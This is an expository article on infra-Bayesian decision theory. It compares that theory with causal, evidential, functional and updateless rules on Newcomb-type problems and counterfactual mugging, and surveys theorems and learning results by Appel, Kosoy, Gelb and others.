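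Hard-coding the predictions doesn't avoid the problem. If Murphy predicts π(n) for an agent that one-boxes for ever, the box stays empty until day n, when the agent contradicts the prediction. With bounded Nirvana, Murphy can choose n so large that the reward comes too late to matter. With infinite Nirvana, Murphy avoids every such prediction, but the set of environments must be closed, so it also contains the limit as n grows, in which the box is always empty and one-boxing never contradicts a prediction. One-boxing for ever then earns nothing in the worst case, while two-boxing for ever earns $1,000 a day, so the agent takes both boxes.

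The repairs for the transparent-box problem also fail here. A ready-made table of outcomes still has to be continuous, and infinitesimal chances of Nirvana don't help when the contradiction can come arbitrarily late.

Excluding this predictor is reasonable if it can only observe the agent's behaviour, since no finite record can show that an agent will never take both boxes. But a predictor that reads source code could easily verify that a one-line program always takes one box. The condition therefore rules out some simple problems along with the strange ones.

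### Counterfactual mugging on a digit of pi

Counterfactual mugging ordinarily uses a coin that could have landed the other way. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaces the coin with the 10,000th digit of pi. If the digit is even, the predictor asks for $100. If it is odd, the predictor pays $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 for an even digit. The agent then learns that the digit is even.

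An agent that doesn't know the digit, and gives odd and even equal probability, calculates as it would for a coin and prefers a policy of paying. An agent that works out the digit before ranking its policies gives the odd case no weight, so paying only loses $100. Both agents are arguably updateless, since each chooses the policy that looked best before the predictor told it anything. Updateless theory doesn't specify how much mathematics an agent may do before it chooses.

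*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues for paying by imagining an AI that must write a program to face the mugging. The AI can't calculate the digit (here the millionth), but its program will be able to. Deciding whether the program should pay amounts to deciding whether to accept a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that treats unknown digits like coin tosses should accept the bet and write a program that pays. The argument is good when the designer has less computing power than its program, but it doesn't apply to an agent that could have calculated the digit from the start.

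If the digit is in fact 8, the odd case is also impossible. Assuming that the digit is 7 implies that 7 equals 8, so 0 equals 1 and $10,000 equals nothing. Ordinary logic then lets the predictor prove both that the agent would pay and that it would not. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* objected that the problem is undefined if the agent checks the digit. When the digit is odd, an agent that checks will find that it is odd, so there is no fact about what it would do after verifying that the digit was even.

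*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes one attempt to make sense of such impossible cases, by rating inconsistent theories by how likely they are to satisfy a randomly chosen consistency requirement. The attempt ran into trouble when the predictor had to work out what the agent would do if a digit were different. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* is more optimistic and calls the general problem of counterfactuals "mostly settled", provided some of the mathematics works out, but proposes lines of research rather than a finished solution.

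Infra-Bayesian theory avoids part of the difficulty because a policy specifies what the agent does on observing "the digit is even", whatever the digit really is. Suppose the agent gets the digit from an external computer and treats it as an observation. If the agent initially gave odd and even equal probability, its offset preserves the $5,000 from the odd case, so the agent pays.

Kosoy's Turing reinforcement learning is a similar arrangement in which an infra-Bayesian agent has a computer to run programs on. She told Filan in 2022 that infra-Bayesianism deals with uncertainty about mathematical facts "to some extent", and does so better when the agent has such a computer.

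However, the answer depends on the agent's initial uncertainty. If it has Knightian uncertainty about whether the digit is odd or even, Murphy makes it even, and the agent refuses because paying would lose $100. If the agent has an interval of probabilities for an even digit, it pays only if the interval's upper bound is below about 0.990. The theory doesn't determine which of these hypotheses an agent should have about a digit it hasn't calculated.

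Repeating the game doesn't settle this either. If the predictor uses a new digit each round, and the agent can't calculate the digits in advance, an agent that pays should earn about $4,950 a round. If the predictor uses the same even digit every time, that agent loses $100 a round. It is unclear from the original puzzle which of these counts as repeating the same game.

A search found no infra-Bayesian treatment of this case. The most relevant work is on the theory's physicalist extension, whose hypotheses also cover computations. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, allows any assignment of outputs to programs as a possible "computational universe". An agent can therefore consider one universe in which the program that calculates the digit returns an odd number and another in which it returns an even one.

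Kosoy and Appel also have to define which of the agent's outputs its policy controls. They count only its responses to histories in which its memories are real and its computer works correctly, because an agent that can't trust its memory or computer can't learn. They describe this definition as tentative.

Taken literally, the definition seems to favour refusing if the agent checks the digit on its computer. In the universe where the digit is odd, the prize depends on what the agent would do if its computer reported an even digit, but a working computer would never report that. The agent's policy therefore doesn't control the response that wins the prize. If Murphy chooses that response, the agent gets no prize. Paying is then worth −$50 if odd and even are equally likely, and refusing is worth nothing. This argument doesn't apply if the agent takes the predictor's word for the digit.

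Kosoy and Appel do not draw this conclusion, and their theory may not yet support one. They proved that physicalist agents evaluate policies as ordinary infra-Bayesian agents do when the environment responds only to actions, but left predictor problems for later work. In those problems, a selfish physicalist agent may count a simulated copy's losses as its own, which could change its answer even when the mugger uses an ordinary coin. Kosoy also told Filan that physicalism adds nothing to the treatment of mathematical uncertainty itself. Whether an infra-Bayesian agent should pay when the coin is a digit of pi therefore remains open.

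## What the general theorems prove about agreement with updateless decision theory

Appel, Kosoy and Gelb have proved theorems about when the infra-Bayesian rule chooses the updateless policy. The table below shows the pattern that these theorems have to explain. Its last row is Kosoy's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an agent plays against itself. The agent sees how a coin landed and then cooperates or defects. The other player's move is what a predictor works out the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

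| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Functional | Infra-Bayesian | Pseudocausal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box | One box | One box | Yes |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay | Yes |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Refuse | Yes |
| Death in Damascus with a coin for sale | Don't buy | Buy | Buy | Buy | Yes |
| Transparent boxes, empty-box variant | Both if empty | Undefined | One if empty | One if empty | Only in the weaker sense |
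| Full-box variant, predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake | Both if full | Both if full | One if full | Tie in one round, one if full in longer games | Yes |
| Full-box variant, perfect predictor | Both if full | Undefined | One if full | Indifferent if full | No |
| Prisoner's Dilemma across a coin toss | Defect | Defect, unless it thinks its two choices are linked | Cooperate | Depends on payoffs in one round, cooperate in longer games | Yes |

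A causal agent in Damascus never buys the coin, because at least one city seems to offer an even chance of survival without paying, whatever the agent believes about Death's plans. Functional and updateless decision theory agree in every row. The infra-Bayesian rule fails permanently only in the full-box variant with a perfect predictor, which is not pseudocausal in either sense, but it may need more than one round to succeed in two of the pseudocausal rows.

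*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* makes a similar comparison and describes infra-Bayesian decision theory as an approximation to functional decision theory. It claims that the approximation has the advantage of being well defined, so a programmer can implement it in a learning agent.

### The 2020 theorem

Appel and Kosoy's most direct result about updateless decision theory is Theorem 6, which they call "Maximin UDT". It concerns policy-selection environments. Like Gelb's function ν, such an environment e returns a probability distribution over the next observation that can depend on the agent's whole policy. If the distribution does not depend on the policy, e is an ordinary environment. The environment can also contain a predictor that makes mistakes.

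Let S be a set of these environments, and write π·e for the distribution over complete courses of events when an agent with policy π is in e. The theorem states that S can always be turned into an acausal hypothesis Θ, and that for every utility function U the same policies maximise both

- the lowest expected utility of U under π·e, over all e in S,
- the infra-Bayesian value of π under Θ.

S must meet a version of the continuity condition on hypotheses that applies to the whole set at once. For any tolerance ε, there must be a time n such that, in every environment in S, two policies that agree up to n make a difference of at most ε to what happens now. A finite set meets this condition if each of its members does, but an infinite set may not. Suppose that S contains, for every number k, a predictor that fills today's box only if the agent will take one box on each of the next k days. Each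 predictor looks only finitely many days ahead, but no single n works for them all.

The proof is easy to follow in outline:

1. For each policy π, list the distributions π·e for every e in S, each with an offset of 0. The lowest expected utility in this list is the worst case of π.
2. The list may not meet the technical conditions for a hypothesis, so add the limits and mixtures of its members, along with any measures that can never be worse for the agent than those already there. None of these additions lowers the minimum. A mixture of two distributions, for instance, cannot have a lower expected utility than both.
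3. Rescale so that the worst possible value is 0 and the best is 1. In general this applies the same shift and the same positive factor to every policy, so the ranking stays the same. Here it changes nothing, because every distribution starts with weight 1 and offset 0.
4. Check that the result varies continuously with the policy. This is where the proof uses the condition on S.

Most of the work therefore goes into showing that Θ is a legitimate hypothesis. The agreement about which policies are best then follows almost immediately.

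### One environment or several

If S has a single member, the worst case over S is the expected utility under that member, so the rule agrees exactly with updateless theory. If S has several members, the rule becomes a worst-case version of updateless theory and can disagree with the usual version, which weighs the possibilities by a prior.

Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem but does not know which of two perfect predictors filled the box. The usual predictor puts in $1 million if it expects the agent to take one box. A contrarian predictor puts in $1 million if it expects the agent to take both. The agent can also decline to play and take $400,000 instead.

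| Policy | Usual predictor | Contrarian | Worst case | Average if the usual predictor has probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 | $900,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $101,000 |
| Walk away | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |

An agent using the worst-case rule walks away, while an updateless agent with this prior takes one box. No prior would lead the updateless agent to walk away. If the usual predictor has probability p, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000p dollars and two-boxing is worth 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p dollars, so the better of the two is always worth at least $500,500. Worst-case updateless theory is therefore not equivalent to ordinary updateless theory with a pessimistic prior.

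An infra-Bayesian agent can still reproduce the ordinary version by treating the two predictors as separate hypotheses, with prior weights of 0.9 and 0.1, instead of putting them in one set. The value of each policy is then the weighted average in the last column of the table. Updateless theory with a prior is thus a special case of the infra-Bayesian rule, in which the agent has no Knightian uncertainty. The rule is designed to depart from updateless theory when the agent does have Knightian uncertainty.

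### From tables to environments

Theorem 6 produces a hypothesis that lists what follows from each policy. Two translation theorems show when such a list is equivalent to uncertainty about environments that respond only to actions. Theorem 3.1 covers pseudocausal hypotheses and uses plans that stop after finitely many steps. When a longer plan continues past the end of a shorter one, the translation takes the shorter plan's distributions and adds Nirvana immediately after the next action. A set of ordinary environments can generate the resulting hypothesis, and deleting Nirvana from it recovers the original. Theorem 3.2 does the same for every acausal hypothesis by using infinitesimal probabilities of Nirvana.

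Appel and Kosoy proved that two hypotheses give every policy the same value under every utility function exactly when they are identical after Nirvana is removed, so removing it loses nothing that matters for a decision. With infinite Nirvana, however, removing Nirvana from a set of environments and then putting it back may produce a different set. They say this does not happen if Nirvana is instead worth the best ordinary reward for ever.

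Theorems 6 and 3.1 explain most of the "yes" rows. In a single play of a pseudocausal problem with infinite Nirvana, an agent that considers only ordinary environments makes the same choice as updateless decision theory. The theorems don't explain why the rule chooses correctly in the empty-box variant, because that variant fails the 2020 condition. They also don't apply to bounded Nirvana or to contradictions that delete probability, which are the versions best suited to learning.

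### Gelb's convergence theorem

Gelb proved a theorem for the version with contradictions. It applies to problems that are pseudocausal in her sense, the weaker one, so it covers the empty-box variant. The agent faces the same problem over and over and discounts each later episode by a factor γ. As γ approaches 1, which means that the agent becomes more patient, two things happen:

- The lowest worst-case loss in the encoded problem, where Murphy chooses the predictions, converges to the lowest loss in the true problem, where the predictor is right.
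- Any family of policies that becomes optimal for the encoded problem also becomes optimal for the true one.

L* denotes the lowest true loss in one episode. One half of the proof is that the optimal loss in the encoded problem is at least L*. Murphy can always choose to predict correctly, so no policy has a lower loss in the encoded problem than in the true one.

For the other half, let the agent in every episode follow the optimal policy π* from the definition of pseudocausality. Suppose Murphy predicts some other policy σ, and the agent has no chance of contradicting the prediction. The agent then sees and does what a follower of σ would, so it has the same loss as σ. Pseudocausality implies that σ is then also optimal, so this loss is L*. Any prediction that gives the agent a loss above L* must therefore have some chance of being contradicted.

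An episode has only finitely many possible predictions, so the risk cannot become arbitrarily small. Let α be the highest probability with which a harmful prediction escapes contradiction, which is less than 1. If Murphy makes m harmful predictions, the expected loss is at most the smaller of

α^m and 1 − γ^m + γ^m L*.

The first bound holds because a contradiction deletes the whole course of events, and no loss exceeds 1. The second assumes that the harmful predictions all come at the beginning and cause the maximum loss. Murphy cannot avoid both bounds, because the first is small when m is large and the second is close to L* when m is small, since the first m episodes then barely affect a patient agent's loss.

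In the noisy transparent-box problem, if the predictor fills the box by mistake 1 per cent of the time, α is 0.99 and L* is about 0.001. The two bounds together then limit the average loss to about 0.006 when γ = 0.99999 and about 0.0016 when γ = 0.999999. The theorem therefore guarantees nearly the full million dollars a round only if the agent cares about hundreds of thousands of future rounds.

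The statement about policies follows from the first half of the proof. A policy's true loss is never higher than its loss in the encoded problem, so if the loss in the encoded problem approaches L*, the true loss must too.

This theorem is a harder test than Theorem 6, where the table allows only correct predictions, because Murphy has real alternatives here. But the agreement holds only in the limit, and the agent must be very patient if false predictions are rarely exposed. The theorem also compares two ways of evaluating policies for one known problem, and assumes that the modeller has already encoded ν.

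### Kosoy's comparison with functional theory

Kosoy has since put the four theories into a common framework, in which she calls the infra-Bayesian rule disambiguative decision theory (DDT). The agent's belief is a set Ξ of contributions over complete courses of events, including its own actions. This belief leaves open which policy the agent follows. To evaluate a policy π, the agent keeps only the courses of events whose actions agree with π, which removes the ambiguity and gives the rule its name. The loss of π is

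the maximum over θ in Ξ of the sum of θ(x)L(x), over all courses of events x consistent with π,

and the agent picks the policy with the smallest loss. Consistency with π does the work of the contradiction rule.

A problem in functional decision theory gives, for each policy, a distribution describing what would happen if the agent's procedure produced that policy. Kosoy turns it into a DDT problem by putting all these distributions into one set and closing it under mixtures, which requires no other information. Translating the same problem for an evidential agent also requires the agent's beliefs about which policy it will follow. A causal agent needs those beliefs and an account of what causes what.

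Kosoy calls a problem formally causal if any two policies give the same probability to every course of events that both could produce. DDT agrees with functional theory in a single play of such a problem. When the agent evaluates a policy π, another policy's distribution contributes only the outcomes that both policies could produce. These outcomes have the same probabilities under π's own distribution, so the other distribution can never produce a greater loss than π's own.

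Newcomb's problem is formally causal in this sense because the two policies have no course of events in common. A causal agent still takes both boxes because, on the usual causal account, the box's contents are fixed before the choice. The disagreement comes from that causal assumption, which is not part of the probabilities themselves.

The framework also covers the absent-minded driver problem, which Appel and Kosoy left out in 2020. It requires a list of policies and the outcomes consistent with each, but the policies need not depend on everything the agent has seen. If the driver tosses one coin at each exit, his best policy is to drive on for one result and leave for the other, which is worth $1.25 on average. Kosoy classifies this problem as formally causal, so DDT finds the best policy even if the problem is not repeated. This does not settle whether a driver who remembers nothing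 could learn that policy.

### Stable problems and the need for repetition

Most predictor problems are not formally causal, and for these Kosoy relies on stability, her name for the weaker form of pseudocausality. A problem is stable if every inferior policy has some chance of leading to an action that the optimal policy π* would not take. Every strictly pseudocausal problem is also stable.

Neither condition guarantees that DDT and functional theory agree in a single play. The Prisoner's Dilemma across a coin toss is pseudocausal even in the strict sense, because the coin gives the agent a chance of acting on each half of its policy. Suppose the payoffs, chosen to bring out the difficulty, are $6 each if both cooperate, $4 each if both defect, and $7 for a lone defector and nothing for a lone cooperator.

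An agent that always cooperates earns $6 against a correct prediction. But Murphy can predict that it will cooperate on heads and defect on tails. If the coin lands heads, the agent cooperates against the predicted defection on tails and gets nothing. If it lands tails, the agent contradicts the prediction, which counts as the best outcome, $7. The average is $3.50, whereas an agent that always defects gets at least $4 whatever Murphy predicts. In one round, DDT therefore defects, although cooperation is worth $2 more.

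The 50 per cent chance of exposure here is far from negligible, but it doesn't deter Murphy because a false prediction does so much damage when the agent doesn't expose it. A longer game spreads the damage from one false prediction over all the rounds, while a contradiction still deletes everything. In a game of up to six rounds, Murphy's best plan is to mispredict once, and the worst-case value of always cooperating in n rounds is 6.50 − 3/n dollars a round.

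| Rounds | Always cooperate, worst case per round | Always defect, worst case per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.50 | $4 |
| 2 | $5.00 | $4 |
| 3 | $5.50 | $4 |
| 4 | $5.75 | $4 |
| 6 or more | $6.00 | $4 |

With six rounds, Murphy gains nothing by mispredicting, and with more than six, mispredicting makes it worse off. In both cases, the worst-case value of cooperating equals its true value, $6. A policy's worst-case value cannot exceed its true value, so every inferior policy has a worst-case value below $6, and DDT agrees completely with functional decision theory.

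Kosoy's theorem generalises this to every stable problem, showing that DDT and functional theory agree once the problem is repeated for enough rounds. Problems closer to being unstable need more rounds, as in the noisy transparent boxes, where the game had to be longer when the predictor made mistakes less often. Her definition of repetition assumes that the agent sees the full outcome of every earlier round, but she believes the theorem still holds when the agent sees only part of it.

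She regards the need for repetition as a minor drawback, because an agent has to meet a problem more than once to learn anything about it. That is a fair answer for a theory of learning, but the bounded rule still does not always give the updateless answer to the one-shot puzzles that philosophers usually discuss, even when the agent knows exactly what problem it faces.

### Whether the answer is put in by hand

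One objection to Theorem 6 is that the hypothesis Θ lists what happens to an agent with each policy, so the rule only has to pick the policy with the best outcome. Appel and Kosoy called their own survey of the puzzles "cheating, in a sense" for this reason. They thought it much more interesting to ask whether an agent with a suitably broad prior could learn such a problem by facing it repeatedly.

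The objection is right that, for a single environment, Theorem 6 gives no reason to accept the updateless recommendation beyond those already in the table. The theorem does show that the table can serve as a hypothesis in the wider theory, so an agent can combine it with other hypotheses and update on observations without abandoning its plans. Some tables cannot serve as hypotheses, such as the one for the predictor that looks ahead forever.

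One objection to both updateless and functional decision theory is that neither has an agreed account of what would follow if the agent's policy were different. Kosoy uses functional decision theory as her gold standard, though she considers it ill defined for this reason. She argues that DDT assumes substantially less.

DDT does not label distributions by what the agent would do. In XOR blackmail, functional theory needs two distributions, one labelled "if the agent would pay" and the other "if the agent would refuse". DDT puts both in the same set without labels. The agent can still tell them apart, because one contains letters followed by payment and the other contains letters followed by refusal. In the full-box variant with a perfect predictor, the agent cannot tell the distributions apart this way, because taking both boxes when the large one is empty does not show what the agent would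 have done if it were full. The labels can be recovered from the outcomes only when the problem is pseudocausal in the strict sense.

This leaves the modeller with less to supply, but the modeller still has to choose the distributions. That means ruling out any course of events in which the agent pays the blackmailer and finds termites, which a causal theorist who thinks the letter is already fixed would include. The theorems about DDT take this choice as given, so they can't justify it. Only evidence could favour one choice over another, so the objection is much weaker against an agent that learns its hypothesis than against one that is given it.

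Kosoy has also proposed testing whether an agent given an earlier opportunity to bind itself to a policy would ever strictly prefer to do so. This test doesn't use functional theory as the standard. A causal agent facing Newcomb's problem would bind itself to take one box, and an evidential agent facing XOR blackmail would bind itself to refuse. Kosoy states that an idealised form of DDT, the limit of adding an ever larger constant to every loss, never strictly prefers to bind itself if the game is pseudocausal. She expects an analogous result for ordinary DDT when the game is repeated.

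The test does not depend on what would happen if an algorithm had a different output. But the result covers only the idealised rule, which Kosoy thinks is incompatible with learning. And Schwarz could accept the result without changing his mind, because he agrees that a two-boxer should bind itself in advance but does not regard this as a sign that two-boxing is irrational.

### Which dependence on policy is fair

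Appel and Kosoy wrote in 2020 that policy-selection environments cover any reasonable way the world could depend on an agent's policy. A later example of Kosoy's suggests an exception. An agent that can't choose at random presses button A or button B and then plays Newcomb's problem. The predictor fills the box only if the agent would take one box whichever button it pressed.

An updateless agent takes one box whichever button it presses. But in the 2020 framework, a policy does not specify what the agent would do after an action it never takes. A policy of pressing A therefore does not specify how many boxes the agent would take after pressing the other button, which is half of what the predictor must predict, so Theorem 6 does not apply.

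Kosoy raised the example while discussing infra-Bayesian physicalism. She had been defending pseudocausality as the right standard of fairness, and her husband pointed out that she had mischaracterised the physicalist theory. She then wrote that for physicalist agents pseudocausality "is not quite the right fairness condition". Such an agent should succeed in the repeated full-box problem, which is not pseudocausal, but it might take both boxes in the button problem. It would not regard the version that pressed the other button as really itself, so it would not think its own policy determines that version's choice.

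The physicalist theory may therefore agree with updateless decision theory on a different set of problems. Kosoy has not stated a condition that defines this set, and neither Theorem 6 nor the convergence theorems cover physicalist agents.

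## Whether a learning agent reaches these answers in repeated play

The theorems so far compare policies for an agent that already has the right hypothesis. Kosoy thinks the usual debate between decision theories has the same limitation. She calls causal and evidential decision theory "too toyish" because each assumes that the agent already knows how the world works, in the form the theory requires. She prefers to test whether a learning agent's average reward approaches the best available when it faces an unfamiliar predictor problem many times. She claims that ordinary reinforcement learners generally fail this test and that infra-Bayesian agents pass it whenever the problem is pseudocausal.

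### An ordinary learner meets the mugger

The most familiar reinforcement learners are value-based. They estimate the reward that follows each action in each situation, usually take the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally explore by trying another.

Suppose such a learner plays counterfactual mugging every day with a fresh coin. The predictor knows the probability p with which the learner currently pays on heads, and on tails it awards the $10,000 with the same probability. The learner then has three kinds of experience:

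- On heads, when it pays, it loses $100.
- On heads, when it refuses, it loses nothing.
- On tails, it has no choice to make, and it receives $10,000 with probability p.

The learner's choice doesn't affect the next day, so future rewards add the same amount to its estimates for paying and for refusing. The estimate for paying settles $100 lower, and the learner soon pays only when it explores.

Its average daily earnings are 0.5 × (−$100p) + 0.5 × $10,000p = $4,950p. A learner that pays only when it explores, on 2 per cent of heads, earns $99 a day, while one that always pays earns $4,950. More experience doesn't help, because the learner's estimates are accurate in that paying costs $100 for any given p. Its tails days become less profitable as p falls, but it attributes the drop to tails and never to its choice on heads.

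The original Newcomb's problem can be easier. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that unmodified learners learned to take the action with the highest expected utility in a Newcomb-type task and in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Whether a learner succeeds depends on what the predictor predicts. If it predicts each action, including exploratory ones, a habitual two-boxer that tries taking one box finds it full. If it predicts only the probability of each action, the two-boxer nearly always finds that box empty and gets no evidence in favour of one-boxing.

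### Policies that survive their own prediction

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies the harder case, in which rewards depend on the learner's probabilities. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 with a probability equal to the learner's probability of one-boxing.

| Probability of one-boxing | Average reward when it one-boxes | Average reward when it two-boxes | Overall average |
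|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing in every row, but the overall average rises with the probability of one-boxing. A value-based learner compares the payoffs of the two actions (the middle columns), so it shifts toward two-boxing and ends with 5 instead of 10.

Bell and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose a learner takes the actions with the highest estimated values in the limit, and its estimates become accurate if it settles on a policy. Then any policy it settles on must be ratifiable, meaning that every action the policy takes is the best one available given how the environment responds to that policy. The only ratifiable policy in the table is to always take both boxes.

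A learner may also never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes its currently favoured action can't adopt that policy, so it never converges. Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three actions in which another common type of learner fails to converge, although it can mix its actions evenly. A ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, so these learners fail to converge even though such a policy exists.

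The theorem assumes continued exploration. A learner that stops trying two-boxing early enough may keep one-boxing forever, but only because it never discovers the extra 5. In some games the best policy is ratifiable. For example, the best policy in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the learner's probabilities is to play each move a third of the time, and some value-based learners do find it.

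These results fit Kosoy's concession that ordinary learners can solve the original problem. Bell and colleagues point out that in most versions the predictor foresees the action itself with a fixed accuracy, so the problem can be modelled as an ordinary environment. They consider their own version more realistic for software, because a program can act pseudo-randomly while its probabilities can be read from its source code.

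### Learning about whole plans

The theorem doesn't cover a learner that scores whole plans. Such a learner could choose "pay on heads" or "refuse on heads" before each toss, follow that plan, and score it by its total earnings in that round. If the predictor foresees which plan the learner has chosen, the paying plan averages $4,950 and the refusing plan averages $0, so the learner learns to pay.

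If the predictor foresees only the probability p of choosing the paying plan, the prize is equally likely under both plans. The paying plan then averages $50 less, and the learner again drifts towards refusing. The outcome therefore depends on whether the learner can hide its random choices from the predictor. Similarly, Kosoy thinks that giving an infra-Bayesian agent random choices that Murphy cannot observe would leave the theory unable to represent predictor problems, or at least many of them.

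She also acknowledges that applying an existing algorithm for adversarial games to whole policies would be enough if learning time didn't matter. She dismisses this as blind trial and error because the learner doesn't exploit any regularity in the world. The method soon becomes impractical as the number of policies grows. An agent that may face 20 different observations in a round, with two actions for each, has 1,048,576 policies to try.

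Blind trial has one advantage over the infra-Bayesian rule. In the full-box variant with a perfect predictor, a learner that adopts the plan "take one box if the large box is full" finds it full and earns $1 million. It gives that plan a high score and the two-boxing plan a score of $1,000. An agent can therefore learn through repeated play to succeed in a problem that isn't pseudocausal, provided the predictor foresees the plan for each round and the agent records which plan it was following. The impossibility theorem that Kosoy suspects could apply only to more ambitious learners than this one.

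### Regret and learnability

To define learning for infra-Bayesian agents, Appel and Kosoy use a discount factor γ, which gives round n a weight of (1 − γ)γⁿ. An agent with γ close to 1 can afford a long period of experiment. For a hypothesis Θ, let V(π) be the worst-case expected utility of policy π. The regret of π on Θ is

R(π, Θ) = (the highest V of any policy) − V(π).

A collection of hypotheses is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose regret on every hypothesis in the collection tends to zero as γ approaches 1. The same family must work for all the hypotheses because the agent doesn't know which of them is true. When γ is close to 1, an agent following these policies secures nearly as much as it could have guaranteed had it known the true hypothesis from the start.

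Proposition 12 of their 2020 work concerns an agent with a prior over such a collection. It states that if the collection is learnable at all, the policies that are optimal for the prior learn it. The proof is short if every hypothesis has positive weight. The optimal agent's regret, averaged by those weights, can't exceed the average regret of the family that learns, which tends to zero. No regret is negative, so

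regret on hypothesis i ≤ (average regret) / (prior weight of i).

If the average regret is 0.0002 and a hypothesis has a weight of 0.01, the regret under that hypothesis is at most 0.02. For any fixed weight, this bound falls to zero as the agent becomes more patient, but an agent that considers a predictor very unlikely may need to be very patient before the bound is useful.

The proposition does not determine which collections are learnable. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, by David Matolcsi, gives the standard example of a collection that is not. In one environment, a certain first move leads to heaven forever and any other leads to hell. In a second environment, the results are reversed. No policy has low regret in both. Actions with such irreversible consequences are called traps, and infra-Bayesian agents are as vulnerable to them as Bayesian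 ones.

Predictors can also create traps. Suppose one predictor fills every later box if the agent takes one box on the first day, and another fills every later box if the agent takes both. The agent could easily handle either predictor if it knew which one it faced, but it can't find out before making its first choice.

Matolcsi also presents two theorems showing that certain classes of hypotheses are learnable. The first covers hypotheses in which the possible outcomes of a round depend only on that round's action. The second covers hypotheses with finitely many hidden states, provided the agent can always get from any state to any other, whatever Murphy does. Predictor problems with hard-coded predictions don't obviously satisfy either condition, because the prediction is a hidden part of the state and the agent can't force Murphy to make any particular prediction. A permanent Nirvana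 also breaks the second condition, because the agent never leaves it, although getting stuck there isn't harmful, since it is the best possible state.

Kosoy remarks that it is fairly clear that the absence of traps is enough for learnability. Her example is a finite set of hypotheses about a world divided into episodes, with nothing carried over from one episode to the next. A short list of repeated predictor problems fits this description. It is much harder to show that a broad collection of hypotheses, one that an agent might have without being told about predictors, is learnable and also contains the encoded paradoxes.

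### Learning whether a mugger is honest

In a simple example of learning when Murphy can make false predictions, an agent doesn't know whether it faces an honest mugger or a fraud. Either one tosses a coin every round and asks for $100 on heads. On tails, the honest mugger pays $10,000 to an agent that would have paid on heads, while the fraud never pays anything.

The agent could pay until the coin has landed tails m times. From then on, it always pays if any of those tails brought a prize and always refuses if none did. With a fair coin and m = 1, a fraud collects $100 on average from the agent before the first tails exposes him. This loss becomes negligible when averaged over an ever longer future. An honest, accurate predictor pays out on the first tails, so the agent gives up nothing.

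But Murphy may predict wrongly. Suppose the coin lands heads only one time in ten, so paying an honest mugger is worth $8,990 a round. Murphy can predict refusal until the agent gives up on paying. From then on the prediction is correct, and the agent never gets a prize. This strategy fails if the coin lands heads before the agent gives up, because the agent then pays and contradicts the prediction. With m = 1, the strategy works nine times in ten. If a contradiction deletes the whole course of events and so counts as $10,000 a round, the agent's worst case is only $1,000 a round in the long run.

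An agent that waits for more tails is safer from Murphy's trick. With m = 22, the chance of 22 tails without any heads is 0.9²², or about 0.098. The trick would then leave the agent with the equivalent of about $9,015 a round, so Murphy does better to predict correctly. With m = 21, the trick would still be worthwhile for Murphy. A fraud takes an average of $244 from the agent that waits for 22 tails, which is still negligible over a long enough life.

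The agent learns to pay, and its worst-case value approaches the true value. But the example doesn't show that the agent needed infra-Bayesian methods. A Bayesian who listed how each mugger would respond to each policy could expose the fraud after one flip landed tails, at an average cost of $11. The infra-Bayesian agent spends the rest of the $244 guarding against false predictions that an honest mugger never makes.

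### A standard without an algorithm

Kosoy's claim that infra-Bayesian agents provably pass her test combines two results. Proposition 12 implies that an optimal agent has low regret on the encoded problem if the problem belongs to a learnable collection. Gelb's convergence theorem then implies that an agent with low regret there gets nearly the best reward against the real predictor.

In the same discussion she conceded that infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning is "just a desideratum, not a concrete algorithm". The definition of an optimal agent specifies what the agent must achieve but gives no practical way to calculate its policy. Matolcsi notes that even for ordinary hypotheses, finding the optimal policy for a prior is usually computationally intractable. Researchers therefore look for algorithms that aren't optimal but whose regret shrinks at a known rate.

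Kosoy's notes include a simple model of how this can work. Each hypothesis is a point in a vector space, and an outcome is consistent with a hypothesis if a certain linear equation holds. In each round, the agent does the following:

1. It discards every hypothesis that an earlier outcome has contradicted.
2. Among the rest, it picks the hypothesis that promises the highest worst-case reward.
3. It takes the action that secures that reward if the hypothesis is true.

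The agent chooses between hypotheses optimistically but assumes the worst case within each one. If it gets less than the minimum payoff its chosen hypothesis predicts, that hypothesis is false. The outcome also gives a new equation that the true hypothesis satisfies and the discarded one doesn't, which removes at least one dimension from the space of remaining candidates. In a 10-dimensional space, this can happen at most 10 times.

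In 2024 Kosoy published a fuller theory of imprecise bandits. A bandit problem is a repeated choice between options with unknown rewards. In the imprecise version, each option has a fixed but unknown credal set, and an adversary picks a distribution from that set in every round. For certain collections with a linear structure, total regret over n rounds grows roughly as √n, so average regret per round shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

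In 2025, Appel and Kosoy extended this approach to what they call robust online decision making. Each hypothesis assigns a convex set of outcome distributions to each decision, and the adversary may respond to everything that has happened so far. Their upper and lower bounds on regret determine which collections of hypotheses an agent can learn at a power-law rate, meaning that average regret over n rounds shrinks at least as fast as some fixed power of 1/n. Appel and Kosoy consider only how many rounds learning takes, not how much computing time it needs.

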